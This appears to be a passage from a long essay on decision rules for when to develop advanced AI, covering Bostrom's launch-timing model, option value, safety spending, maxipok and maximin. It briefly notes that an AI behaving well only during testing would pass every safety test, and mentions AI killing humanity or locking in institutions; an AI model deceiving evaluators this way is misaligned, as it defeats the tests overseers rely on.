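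Suppose the remaining risk is *P*, and consider what a little more waiting does for one person, measured per year of waiting. She gets a year of ordinary life. The launch becomes safer by *rP*, and because a successful launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years to her, that adds *rP*/*m*₁ years. But she has a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch, which would cost her the (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years she could otherwise expect from it. She should stop waiting when the gains no longer exceed the loss:

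$$1 + \frac{rP}{m_1} = \frac{m_0(1-P)}{m_1}, \quad\text{so}\quad P^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

The starting risk doesn't appear in the answer. It affects how long people must wait for the risk to fall to *P*\*, but not the risk they should accept when they launch. If the risk is below *P*\* already, they should launch at once. Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Safety progress per year | Risk at launch, if waiting is worthwhile | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk | Wait from an 80% risk |
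|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Faster progress always lowers the risk worth accepting, because each month of waiting then reduces the risk by more. With no progress, the formula gives the same acceptable risk as the go/no-go model, 97%. Waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress. If the risk starts at 50%, people should launch at once when progress is very slow, because waiting gains them little, and wait less than two years when it is very fast, because the safety work is soon done.

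The delay in the worked example halves the risk in ten years, a fall of about 6.7% a year. At that rate *P*\* is 26%. Under Bostrom's model, it would therefore be best to launch immediately if the risk is 10%, the best guess, and to wait only a little over two years even if it is 30%. The wait is this short because *m*₀ is the rate at which individual people die, 2.5% a year. Someone who cared only about whether humanity survives would use the much smaller background risk instead, and would wait far longer.

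### Impatience and better lives

Discounting makes the decision-maker in Bostrom's model more cautious, at least at first, because most of the years that a successful launch would add are far in the future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, his middle discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the wait before launch from 9.4 years to 11.3 and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 15.1%.

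If life after the launch is also twice as good, the same discounting has the opposite effect. It raises the best launch risk from 18.9% to 24.7%, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life to begin. Diminishing returns to extra years favour more caution, but Bostrom finds that they don't change the results dramatically.

Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching regardless of the risk. With 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, *P*\* never rises above 34%, however good life after the launch may be. In Jones's growth model, where the planner had to choose between AI now and no AI ever, infinite utility justified any risk short of certain extinction. A planner who can wait does better by making success more likely before launching.

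### Pausing after the system exists

Safety progress probably won't be steady. Researchers now have to work on the predecessors of the systems that worry them most. Once they have a system capable of superintelligence, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then roughly the old pace for several years, and finally very slow progress as the tractable problems run out.

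Suppose a finished system has a 15% risk of catastrophe. By the formula for *P*\*, people should launch it immediately if progress cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. If having the system raises that rate to 50%, they should wait about two years, provided the burst lasts that long. If the burst ends after one year, the risk will have fallen to 7.5%, and they should launch then, because at the old rate the deaths during further waiting would outweigh the reduction in risk.

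In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at this stage lasts a few months or years. If the chooser also controls the pace before the system exists, it is often best to speed up that earlier stage to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This advice is risky if the pause might not happen. A company that hurries towards a dangerous system gives up years of moderate safety progress for a chance at faster progress later. If a rival is close behind when the company gets there, the company may launch without pausing. Bostrom himself says the pause depends on the choices of whoever is in charge at the time, and that leading companies are at most a few months apart.

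Bostrom's waiting times also assume that people keep dying at about today's rate. If they knew that medicine, without superintelligence, would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would do them less harm than a ten-year wait does now. He accepts that this could postpone the best launch date considerably, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

### Tests that can change the decision

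Bostrom also models a case where nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, unlike in the earlier models. Its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, the developers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass then lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is therefore to launch when a condition is met, such as enough passes, rather than on a fixed date. Bostrom finds that this typically leads to a launch within a year or two, or later if the system starts out very dangerous. Tests make people better off on average, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by preventing a reckless one.

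These tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since systems with those risks would pass 90% and 80% of the time. These pass rates assume, optimistically, that a system is as likely to fail a test as to cause a catastrophe after launch. An AI that behaved well only during testing would pass every time. The results are also useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

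### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the general principle behind such tests by studying decisions about wild land. A government can develop a tract now, or preserve it and decide later. Development is irreversible, and the future benefits of developing and preserving it are both uncertain. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that the prospect of learning more is itself a reason to preserve the land for now.

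Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let *U* be the later value of the land if it is still wild and *D* its value if developed. A government that preserves the land now can learn what *U* and *D* are and then take the better one, so it expects to get the average of the larger value. An analyst who replaces both with their averages at the start credits the government only with the larger average. The difference is the option value:

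$$E[\max(U,D)] - \max(E[U],E[D]) \geq 0.$$

Option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they care only about expected value. Henry (1974) also reached this conclusion in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including him, used the averages anyway.

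In a variation on the worked example, AI has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being fatal no matter when people build it. Building now is still worth 90. Ten years of research would not make AI safer but would reveal whether it is safe or fatal. If people would build it whatever the result, delay would be worth only 0.99 × 0.9 × 95, or 84.6. If they would abandon AI on learning that it is fatal, they would save a future with an expected value of 57 in the 10% of cases where it is. That adds 5.7 and raises the value of delay to 90.3, slightly more than building now.

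New information is valuable only if it could change the decision. If ten years of research could show only whether the risk is 1% or 19%, people in the example would build AI either way, so the information would be worth nothing to them. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis accordingly makes option value conditional on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

The value of waiting also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But people may learn much of what they want to know about superintelligence only by building systems close to it, which is also why Bostrom wants to reach that stage quickly. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours waiting in a wide range of economic models, but not when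 people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument to technologies such as AI. In their model, industries can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some industries that have switched can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

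The planner in this model cares only about expected value, but still adopts the technology gradually. An industry should switch only when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. In the numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

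If it grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total, so a short delay costs relatively little and a permanent loss costs more. (This result depends on the damage being large. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds adoption up.)

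The 40 and 60 years are too long to apply directly to advanced AI. In the example, the two technologies start out equally good, so at first the planner gives up almost nothing by waiting. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon after launch would give up much more. Gradual adoption in the example also protects industries that have not switched yet, but it would not protect anybody from a single AI system capable of killing everyone. People would have to learn about that kind of harm before the first launch.

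Competition can remove the benefit of waiting even if everyone would gain from a joint delay. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, a country that waits either loses its independence to a rival with a successful AI or is destroyed in the catastrophe that the rival's AI causes. The prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't give either side a reason to slow down, since neither can escape it by waiting alone. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies have a further reason to hurry because they bear only part of the damage they might do.

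### How a pause could go wrong

Option value is a reason to prefer a choice that people can undo, and a pause is not always easy to undo. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides postponing the benefits of AI.

A pause in AI development could make the eventual launch more dangerous in several ways. Development could move to less careful countries, secret projects or the military. Regulatory paperwork could crowd out real safety work. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended, with no experience of intermediate systems to prepare people for it. A pause that came too early could also look pointless and make people unwilling to stop again when stopping would help more.

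Other dangers would arise during the wait. Countries might cheat on an agreement or fight over accusations of cheating, and existing AI would continue to pose risks that better AI could have reduced. Strict enforcement might require a system of control that outlasted the emergency. Finally, a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, since they could postpone the launch each time the date arrived.

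The worked example shows roughly how much that last danger matters. At a 20% risk from AI, delay is worth 84.6 and building now is worth 80. But if the delay had more than a 17% chance of becoming permanent, building now would have the higher expected value. At a 30% risk, that chance would have to exceed 43%.

Bostrom's list of failures shows that the kind of pause matters, but it cannot show that a pause is a bad idea, because he puts no probabilities on the failures. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. It may therefore last only a few months. A government moratorium or a treaty could last longer, but could also become permanent or lead developers to work in secret. Bostrom also allows that a failed campaign for a pause might win more money for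 safety research.

### How much to spend on safety

Spending may reduce the risk without delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI anyway and asks what share of GDP they should spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

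How much people should spend depends on how well the spending reduces the risk. In his model, they give up some consumption for a number of years and then face a single risk of extinction, which their spending has reduced. They should spend up to the point where another dollar would be worth as much to them in consumption as in added safety.

His baseline is a 1% risk with ten years to prepare. Half of the risk is beyond anyone's power to remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest, and each further year's worth would halve what remained. On these assumptions the best share is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which brings the risk down from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

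| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years to prepare | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present-day population | 29.5% |

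The best share to spend falls slightly if spending is very effective, because less money then eliminates most of the removable risk, and it falls to zero if spending is ineffective enough. For example, if spending a year's GDP eliminated only a tenth of the removable risk, even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending.

Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the assumptions at random from wide ranges, including initial risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% in about two-thirds. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP on lowering the risk, or more than $310 billion a year.

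The 8.1% is an average over people who each know how dangerous AI is and how well their spending works. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either. With Jones's ranges and ten years to prepare, the budget with the highest expected value is about 12% of GDP. It is higher because spending too much where it does little good is a smaller mistake than spending too little where it would save many lives.

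All of these results assume that spending can only reduce the danger. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post about Jones's paper, doubted this. The commenter observed that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, so a sudden $100 billion a year might do net harm. Jones's formula doesn't allow for that possibility, and his figures for how much spending reduces the risk are assumptions. His slides for a July 2025 talk on the paper still list the evidence on whether such spending works as an open question.

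## Maxipok: maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe

Maxipok is the rule to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines as "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". All OK outcomes count the same, however good they are, and so do all catastrophes. Unlike Bostrom's timing model and Jones's growth models, maxipok doesn't weigh the danger of AI against what people would gain from it, such as longer lives or higher consumption.

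In the worked example, the five points that humanity loses by waiting ten years therefore drop out. Building now and delay tie when

$$1-p = 0.99\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{0.01}{0.505} \approx 2.0\%.$$

Maxipok favours delay when the risk is above 2.0%, while expected value favours it only above 11.2%. The thresholds differ only because late success is worth five points less than early success. If both were worth 100, expected value would also switch to delay at 2.0%.

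### The argument from a vast future

Bostrom thinks that, for anyone who counts future generations, the loss from waiting is far smaller than five points in a hundred, which would seem careless to ignore.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the rule, and a year later he supplied the main argument for it. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a good future lasting *T* years, and that each year is worth the same. Postponing the start by *d* years loses about *d* of them. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by Δ saves Δ*T* years on average. The delay is therefore worthwhile when

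$$d < \Delta\, T.$$

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is just over one billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of more than ten million years. A ten-year delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) quotes Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He meant this for total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being and count future people equally with present ones.

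In his 2013 paper, Bostrom adds that the first years of a great future matter least. A civilization starts with one planet and cannot spread faster than light, so it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use. The argument also holds without space travel. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, about 10^16 lives are at stake. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives on average.

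He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a larger difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history.

Bostrom claims less for the rule than for the argument, calling maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral aim. He means it to help altruists set priorities, since he thinks they have too little time and money to waste on projects that merely feel good. The 2013 version also limits the rule to action out of "impersonal" concern for humankind as a whole. Someone who takes the person-affecting view of Bostrom's 2026 paper can't dismiss a fifty-year delay, because most people alive today would die during it.

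### No fixed limit on the risk

Maxipok requires choosing the safest available option, even if that option is very dangerous. At *p* = 2%, building now carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and delay carries a 1.99% risk, so someone who follows the rule refuses to build now. At *p* = 40%, delay carries a 20.8% risk, which she accepts if the only alternative is to build now.

At a 2% risk, refusing to build now lowers the expected value from 98 to 93.1. Out of 10,000 worlds, 9,801 survive if they wait and 9,800 if they build now, so waiting saves one world while the other 9,800 each lose five points of value. Applied literally, maxipok would require people to sacrifice any benefit for the smallest reduction in risk.

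The rule can also justify a dangerous launch. If a company were sure that a rival would otherwise launch a system with a 30% risk of existential catastrophe, maxipok would favour launching the company's own system if that carried a 20% risk. If the rival agreed not to launch, maxipok would require the company to hold back.

For a choice between building now and waiting, only two facts matter. If the wait carries a background risk *b* and removes a fraction *f* of the danger from AI, the break-even risk is

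$$p^* = \frac{b}{1-(1-b)(1-f)}.$$

With a background risk of 3% instead of 1%, the break-even risk in the example rises from 2.0% to 5.8%. If the background risk stays at 1% but the delay removes only a tenth of the danger instead of half, the break-even risk rises to 9.2%.

Maxipok also favours a much longer wait than Bostrom's timing model does, because it replaces the individual death rate with the background risk to humanity as a whole, which is about 0.1% a year in the worked example. If *β* is that yearly background risk and *r* is again the rate at which safety work reduces the danger, the chance of an OK outcome is highest when people launch at a remaining risk of

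$$P^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta+r}.$$

If the risk halves every ten years, *P*\* is about 1.4%. The risk takes 28 years to fall to that level from 10% and 44 years from 30%, compared with zero and a little over two years in Bostrom's model.

### What counts as OK

Whether maxipok could ever favour giving up AI for good depends on what "OK" means. The 2013 paper describes four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity may go extinct. It may survive but stagnate, never reaching "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. It may reach maturity in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value, for instance if machines without consciousness replace people. Or it may reach maturity with good prospects but later permanently lose them.

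If humanity never built advanced AI, it would have stagnated in this sense. Bostrom includes superintelligent artificial minds among the things a mature civilization could create, and one of his examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He wrote as early as 2002 that failing to develop technological civilization would be an existential disaster. People in such a world might live well, but that wouldn't affect whether it had stagnated, because his test for stagnation is purely descriptive. His general definition of existential catastrophe also requires a drastic loss of potential. He would consider this loss drastic, because he expects nearly all the value of the future to come from what mature technology makes possible.

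On Bostrom's definition, then, never building AI has no chance of an OK outcome, and maxipok always ranks it last. If OK means only that humanity survives, its chance is 95%, and it beats a ten-year delay when

$$0.95 > 0.99\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad p > 8.1\%.$$

| Risk from AI | Best option by expected value | Best by maxipok, on Bostrom's definition | Best by maxipok, if OK means survival |
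|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| 5% | Build now | Delay | Delay |
| 10% | Build now | Delay | Never build |
| 30% | Delay | Delay | Never build |
| 90% | Never build | Delay | Never build |

The last row shows that maxipok is not always the more cautious rule. At a 90% risk, someone who uses it with Bostrom's definition would turn down a 95% chance of surviving without AI and choose to delay and then launch, with a 54% chance of survival.

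The definition of "OK" matters just as much when a pause could become permanent. Suppose the risk from AI is 30%. On Bostrom's definition, delay is worse than building now if it has more than a 17% chance of becoming permanent. Under expected value, the threshold is 43%. If "OK" means survival, a permanent pause is not a drawback, because never building AI is safer than launching it after ten years.

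A third meaning is possible because Bostrom uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, not for the human species. If an AI killed everyone and then built a civilization, intelligent life from Earth would have survived. MacAskill and Assadi consider a variant of maxipok that maximizes only the survival of human-originating civilization, and observe that it would not lead anyone to work on AI alignment. In the worked example, this variant would favour building now at any risk, provided the AI could carry on without people. Bostrom's fuller definition avoids this result if the AI's civilization would be far worse than what people could have achieved, but whether it would be worse is a value judgment.

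According to IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, writers use "existential risk" more often for human extinction alone than in Bostrom's wider sense. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, thinks extinction is a useful concept but doesn't cover all the cases of interest. So two people who both say they want to minimize existential risk could disagree about whether to build AI at all if it posed a 10% risk.

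Someone who can't decide between definitions could average over them. *Success Maximization*, an online forum post, proposes multiplying an option's chance of success under each definition by the probability that the definition is correct, then summing the results. For someone who is 80% sure that survival without AI counts as OK, never building scores 0.8 × 95%, or 76%. At a 30% risk from AI, delay scores 84% because a successful launch is OK under either definition. She would have to be about 89% sure before never building scored higher. A commenter on the post objected that, for some moral theories, any boundary between OK and not OK is basically arbitrary, yet moving it changes how much each theory influences the decision.

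### Safety first in finance

In 1952, A. D. Roy proposed a similar rule for choosing investments, called "safety first". *Comment: "Safety First–An Expected Utility Principle"* (2009) contrasts it with Harry Markowitz's theory, also from 1952. Markowitz's investor maximizes expected utility, while Roy's wants to survive economically and picks the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster. Both theories explain why people spread their money over many assets.

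Roy's rule also requires a line between disaster and everything else. Suppose a cautious portfolio returns 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a bold one returns 10% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If returns follow a bell curve and disaster means losing more than 20%, the cautious portfolio has a 0.6% chance of disaster and the bold one 6.7%. But an investor with a debt to repay might be ruined by any return below 4%. Her chance of disaster is 46% with the cautious portfolio and 38% with the bold one, so under Roy's rule she should choose the bold one.

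The two portfolios tie when the line is at zero. An investor can set her line by looking at her debts, but humanity's line depends on contested views about what makes a future good.

### Permanent losses short of catastrophe

MacAskill and Assadi's main objection is that some changes could make the whole future worse, or better, without being drastic enough to count as existential. To separate these effects, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the decision maker wastes the time or money available. *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With the value of catastrophe set at zero, the action changes expected value by

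$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x-P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x-K_b).$$

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Maxipok takes account only of *P*.

One proposed counterexample to maxipok is a world where small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 100 points, the existential impact is a gain of one point (0.01 × 100) and the trajectory impact is a loss of five. Maxipok favours the government even though the government lowers expected value by four points. By expected value, the government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above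 5%.

The same split explains why the rules disagree in the worked example when the risk is 10%. Compared with building now, delay has an existential impact of +4.05 points and a trajectory impact of −4.70 points. At a 30% risk, the existential impact rises to +14.15 points and the trajectory impact is −4.21 points, so the rules agree.

A supporter of the vast-future argument would reply that waiting ten years can't lose anything like 5% of the value of a billion years, which is right if waiting merely postpones the good future. But if enforcing the pause required a global authority that never gave up its power and made every later century 5% worse, the loss would grow in proportion to the length of the future. At a 10% risk, the pause would then lower expected value however long the future lasted.

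### Are futures nearly all very good or nearly worthless?

Nick Beckstead, then a philosopher at Oxford, had raised a similar objection in 2013. According to MacAskill and Assadi, Bostrom answered that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They define it as the claim that nearly all the probability lies on futures that are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can move the outcome in between. If so, people can make a large difference only by shifting probability from the bad cluster to the good one, as maxipok recommends.

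Bostrom expects two clusters because many sufficiently good civilizations might converge over time on the best path. On this view, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the whole world might discover what is morally valuable and not care. He might even avoid moral arguments so that they couldn't change his mind.

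They also consider a more economic argument. Very rich people run out of selfish ways to spend money, so even a weak wish to do good might eventually direct most of their resources. But some selfish wants have no limit: if many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People's moral aims may also be mistaken, in which case the resources could go into, for example, building endless temples to a favourite god.

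Another defence is that value has a ceiling which any reasonably good future would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future in which a hundred billion people live free and very happy lives, with the Earth's nature restored. By their own common-sense intuitions, no better future could be good enough to justify swapping this one for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of the better one. But the defence works only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilizations to approach it and high enough that humanity isn't already close to it.

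Suffering raises a further difficulty, because there seems to be no limit on how bad a future can be to match the limit on how good it can be. The reachable universe contains about 10^22 star systems. If filling them all with misery would be 10^22 times worse than filling one, even a minuscule chance of such a future would outweigh a utopia near the upper limit of value. Extinction would then look better than survival, contrary to what maxipok assumes.

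MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the last defence they discuss, which is that the best use of resources may be a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. Any future not devoted to that use would then be nearly worthless relative to one that was. The evidence about human experience is thin and points both ways. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may behave the same way.

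They argue that Dichotomy could fail even if the best uses are that much better. Different groups might control different parts of space, and if 30% of all resources went to the best use, the future would have roughly 30% of its possible value. Small changes in those shares would then make small changes in the future's value. This is their most convincing argument, although it works best if only a few groups divide the resources. With many thousands of independent groups, the good and bad uses might average out to a similar total in most futures, and the main task would again be to survive until the division.

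They add that people should be unsure whether Dichotomy holds, and that averaging a two-cluster forecast with a spread-out one leaves plenty of probability in the middle. They concede that this argument is too quick, because the two-cluster possibility could still dominate if far more were at stake in it.

Maxipok could still hold without Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes had lasting effects. Empires and religions come and go, and after a million years their influence might be undetectable. MacAskill and Assadi answer that advanced AI could make institutions permanent. Unlike human officials, AI systems that enforce a constitution could copy themselves exactly, store backups and check their current goals against the originals. Space settlers might also keep the star systems they first claimed, because the vast distances favour defenders. MacAskill and Assadi think such lock-in is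 at least as likely this century as extinction. They offer no calculation to support this, but their critique holds even if the chance of lock-in is modest, because a permanent loss of 5% of the future's value is as bad in expectation as a 5% risk of losing all of it.

### Judging a rule of thumb

To test maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi turn it into the claim that, in the most important decisions, any action close to the best overall must also come close to the largest possible reduction in existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible gain in expected value would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

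Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so the fair test is how often it leads people to good choices compared with other simple rules. The world-government case shows that maxipok sometimes fails, as Bostrom said from the start, but not that it fails often. A defender needs only a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent arrangements that would make the future worse would make it drastically worse. Maxipok would then already count most of them as catastrophes.

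Maxipok is also easy to agree on. Rival governments could promise not to end the world without agreeing on what kind of world they want. MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists focus instead on "grand challenges", events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Applying that test requires estimating how good many different futures would be in which humanity survives, and governments might find it much harder to agree on those estimates.

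This defence is stronger for some users than for others. Maxipok is a reasonable quick filter for a donor with hundreds of possible projects. A government deciding whether to enforce a worldwide pause on AI faces a single, very important choice, and can examine how the safest option would affect everything that follows. If it used maxipok alone, it would ignore a permanent loss of freedom unless the loss was drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

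### How much future the argument needs

The derivation of maxipok also assumes that humanity can last a very long time. Bostrom's 2013 paper reports that typical estimates of existential risk this century are 10% to 20%. If the risk stayed at 10% in every century, humanity could expect to last only about a thousand more years. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about ten years rather than ten million.

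The forecast therefore holds only if the risk falls. Bostrom expects it to fall after technological maturity, because no disaster on a single planet could destroy many self-sustaining space colonies, and few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) notes in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that the versions behind the largest estimates require the risk per century to fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years.

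Thorstad objects to a common way of defending such forecasts, which is to say that they don't have to be likely. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell had written that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to establish high stakes in expectation. Bostrom reasons similarly when he gives a 1% chance to an estimate of 10^52 future lives and works out the value of lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. (On his own figures the answer is 10^30 lives, ten billion times more than he states.)

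Thorstad replies that 1% is not a modest default. He invents a hypothesis on which everyone in the future must listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would readily give it a probability below 10^−100. Countless competing stories about the future can't all be true, so most must have tiny probabilities, and assigning 1% to any one of them requires evidence. The discounts also multiply, so someone who allows 1% for the forecast, 1% for the moral theory and 1% for the decision rule is left with one chance in a million.

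In a comment on Thorstad's post, Yetter-Chappell replied that his 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that the time of perils is far more credible than the carols. Thorstad is right that the figure still needs an argument. But his objection weakens the case for tiny reductions in risk much more than it weakens the case for delay in the worked example. At a 10% risk from AI, delay raises the chance of survival by about four percentage points. If every year after a successful launch counts equally and the future ends on the same date either way, delay is better than building now if that date is more than about 230 years away. At a 2% risk, delay raises the chance of survival by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so the future would have to last about 98,000 years for delay to be better.

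## Maximin and minimax regret

Expected value and maxipok both require a probability of catastrophe. Someone who believes nobody can supply a credible one may prefer a rule that uses only a list of possible states and the value of each option in each state. Maximin is the rule to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. An option's regret in a state is the difference between its value and that of the best option in that state. Minimax regret is the rule to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

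If the patient with a growth leaves it alone, she lives 20 years if it is harmless and 10 if it is dangerous. If she has the operation, she lives 18 years either way. Under maximin she compares the worst outcome of each choice, 10 years and 18 years, and has the operation. Under minimax regret she compares how many years she could lose by choosing wrongly. She would lose 8 years by leaving a dangerous growth alone and 2 by having an unnecessary operation, so she again has the operation. If the operation gave her only 11 years, maximin would still favour it, because 11 is more than 10. Minimax regret would favour leaving the growth alone, because she would lose 9 years by having an unnecessary operation and only 1 by leaving a dangerous growth alone.

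If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the value of option *c* in state *s*, maximin solves

$$\max_{c}\,\min_{s}\; w(c,s)$$

and minimax regret solves

$$\min_{c}\,\max_{s}\,\left[\max_{d}\, w(d,s) - w(c,s)\right].$$

The quantity in brackets is the regret of option *c* in state *s*, which is how far *c* falls short of the best option *d* in that state.

Maximin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed a general theory of decisions in papers such as *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949). Leonard Savage, also a statistician, proposed minimax regret in a 1951 review of Wald's work. According to Dominitz and Manski, Savage thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst states. In *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), he recalls that Wald never argued for his own rule and said only that it might appeal to some people. Savage preferred the word "loss" to "regret" because he found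 "regret" too emotional and because it wrongly suggests that people always discover their mistakes.

A simpler way to decide without probabilities is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024), because someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think they are equal. The result also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If AI can go either well or badly, the risk of it going badly is 50%, but if "well" is split into two cases, the risk falls to a third.

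### A worst case under every option

Humanity can go extinct under all three options in the worked example, so each has a worst outcome of 0 and maximin ranks them equally, even though the risk of extinction is 5% under one option and perhaps 30% under another.

Bostrom distinguishes maxipok from maximin by pointing out that nobody can remove existential risk completely. He gives the example of a change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could destroy us at any moment. The worst case for every action is therefore imminent extinction, so maximin favours whichever action does the most good before then. He writes that this implies we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". If extinction is imminent, money spent on a party would bring some enjoyment, while money spent on AI safety would be wasted.

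A supporter of maximin might leave out background risk, arguing that a decision about AI should depend only on dangers that AI creates. Never building AI then guarantees 60, while building it, now or later, could yield 0. Maximin therefore forbids building at any *p* above zero, even one in a trillion. If *p* were exactly zero, building now would guarantee 100 and be the best option.

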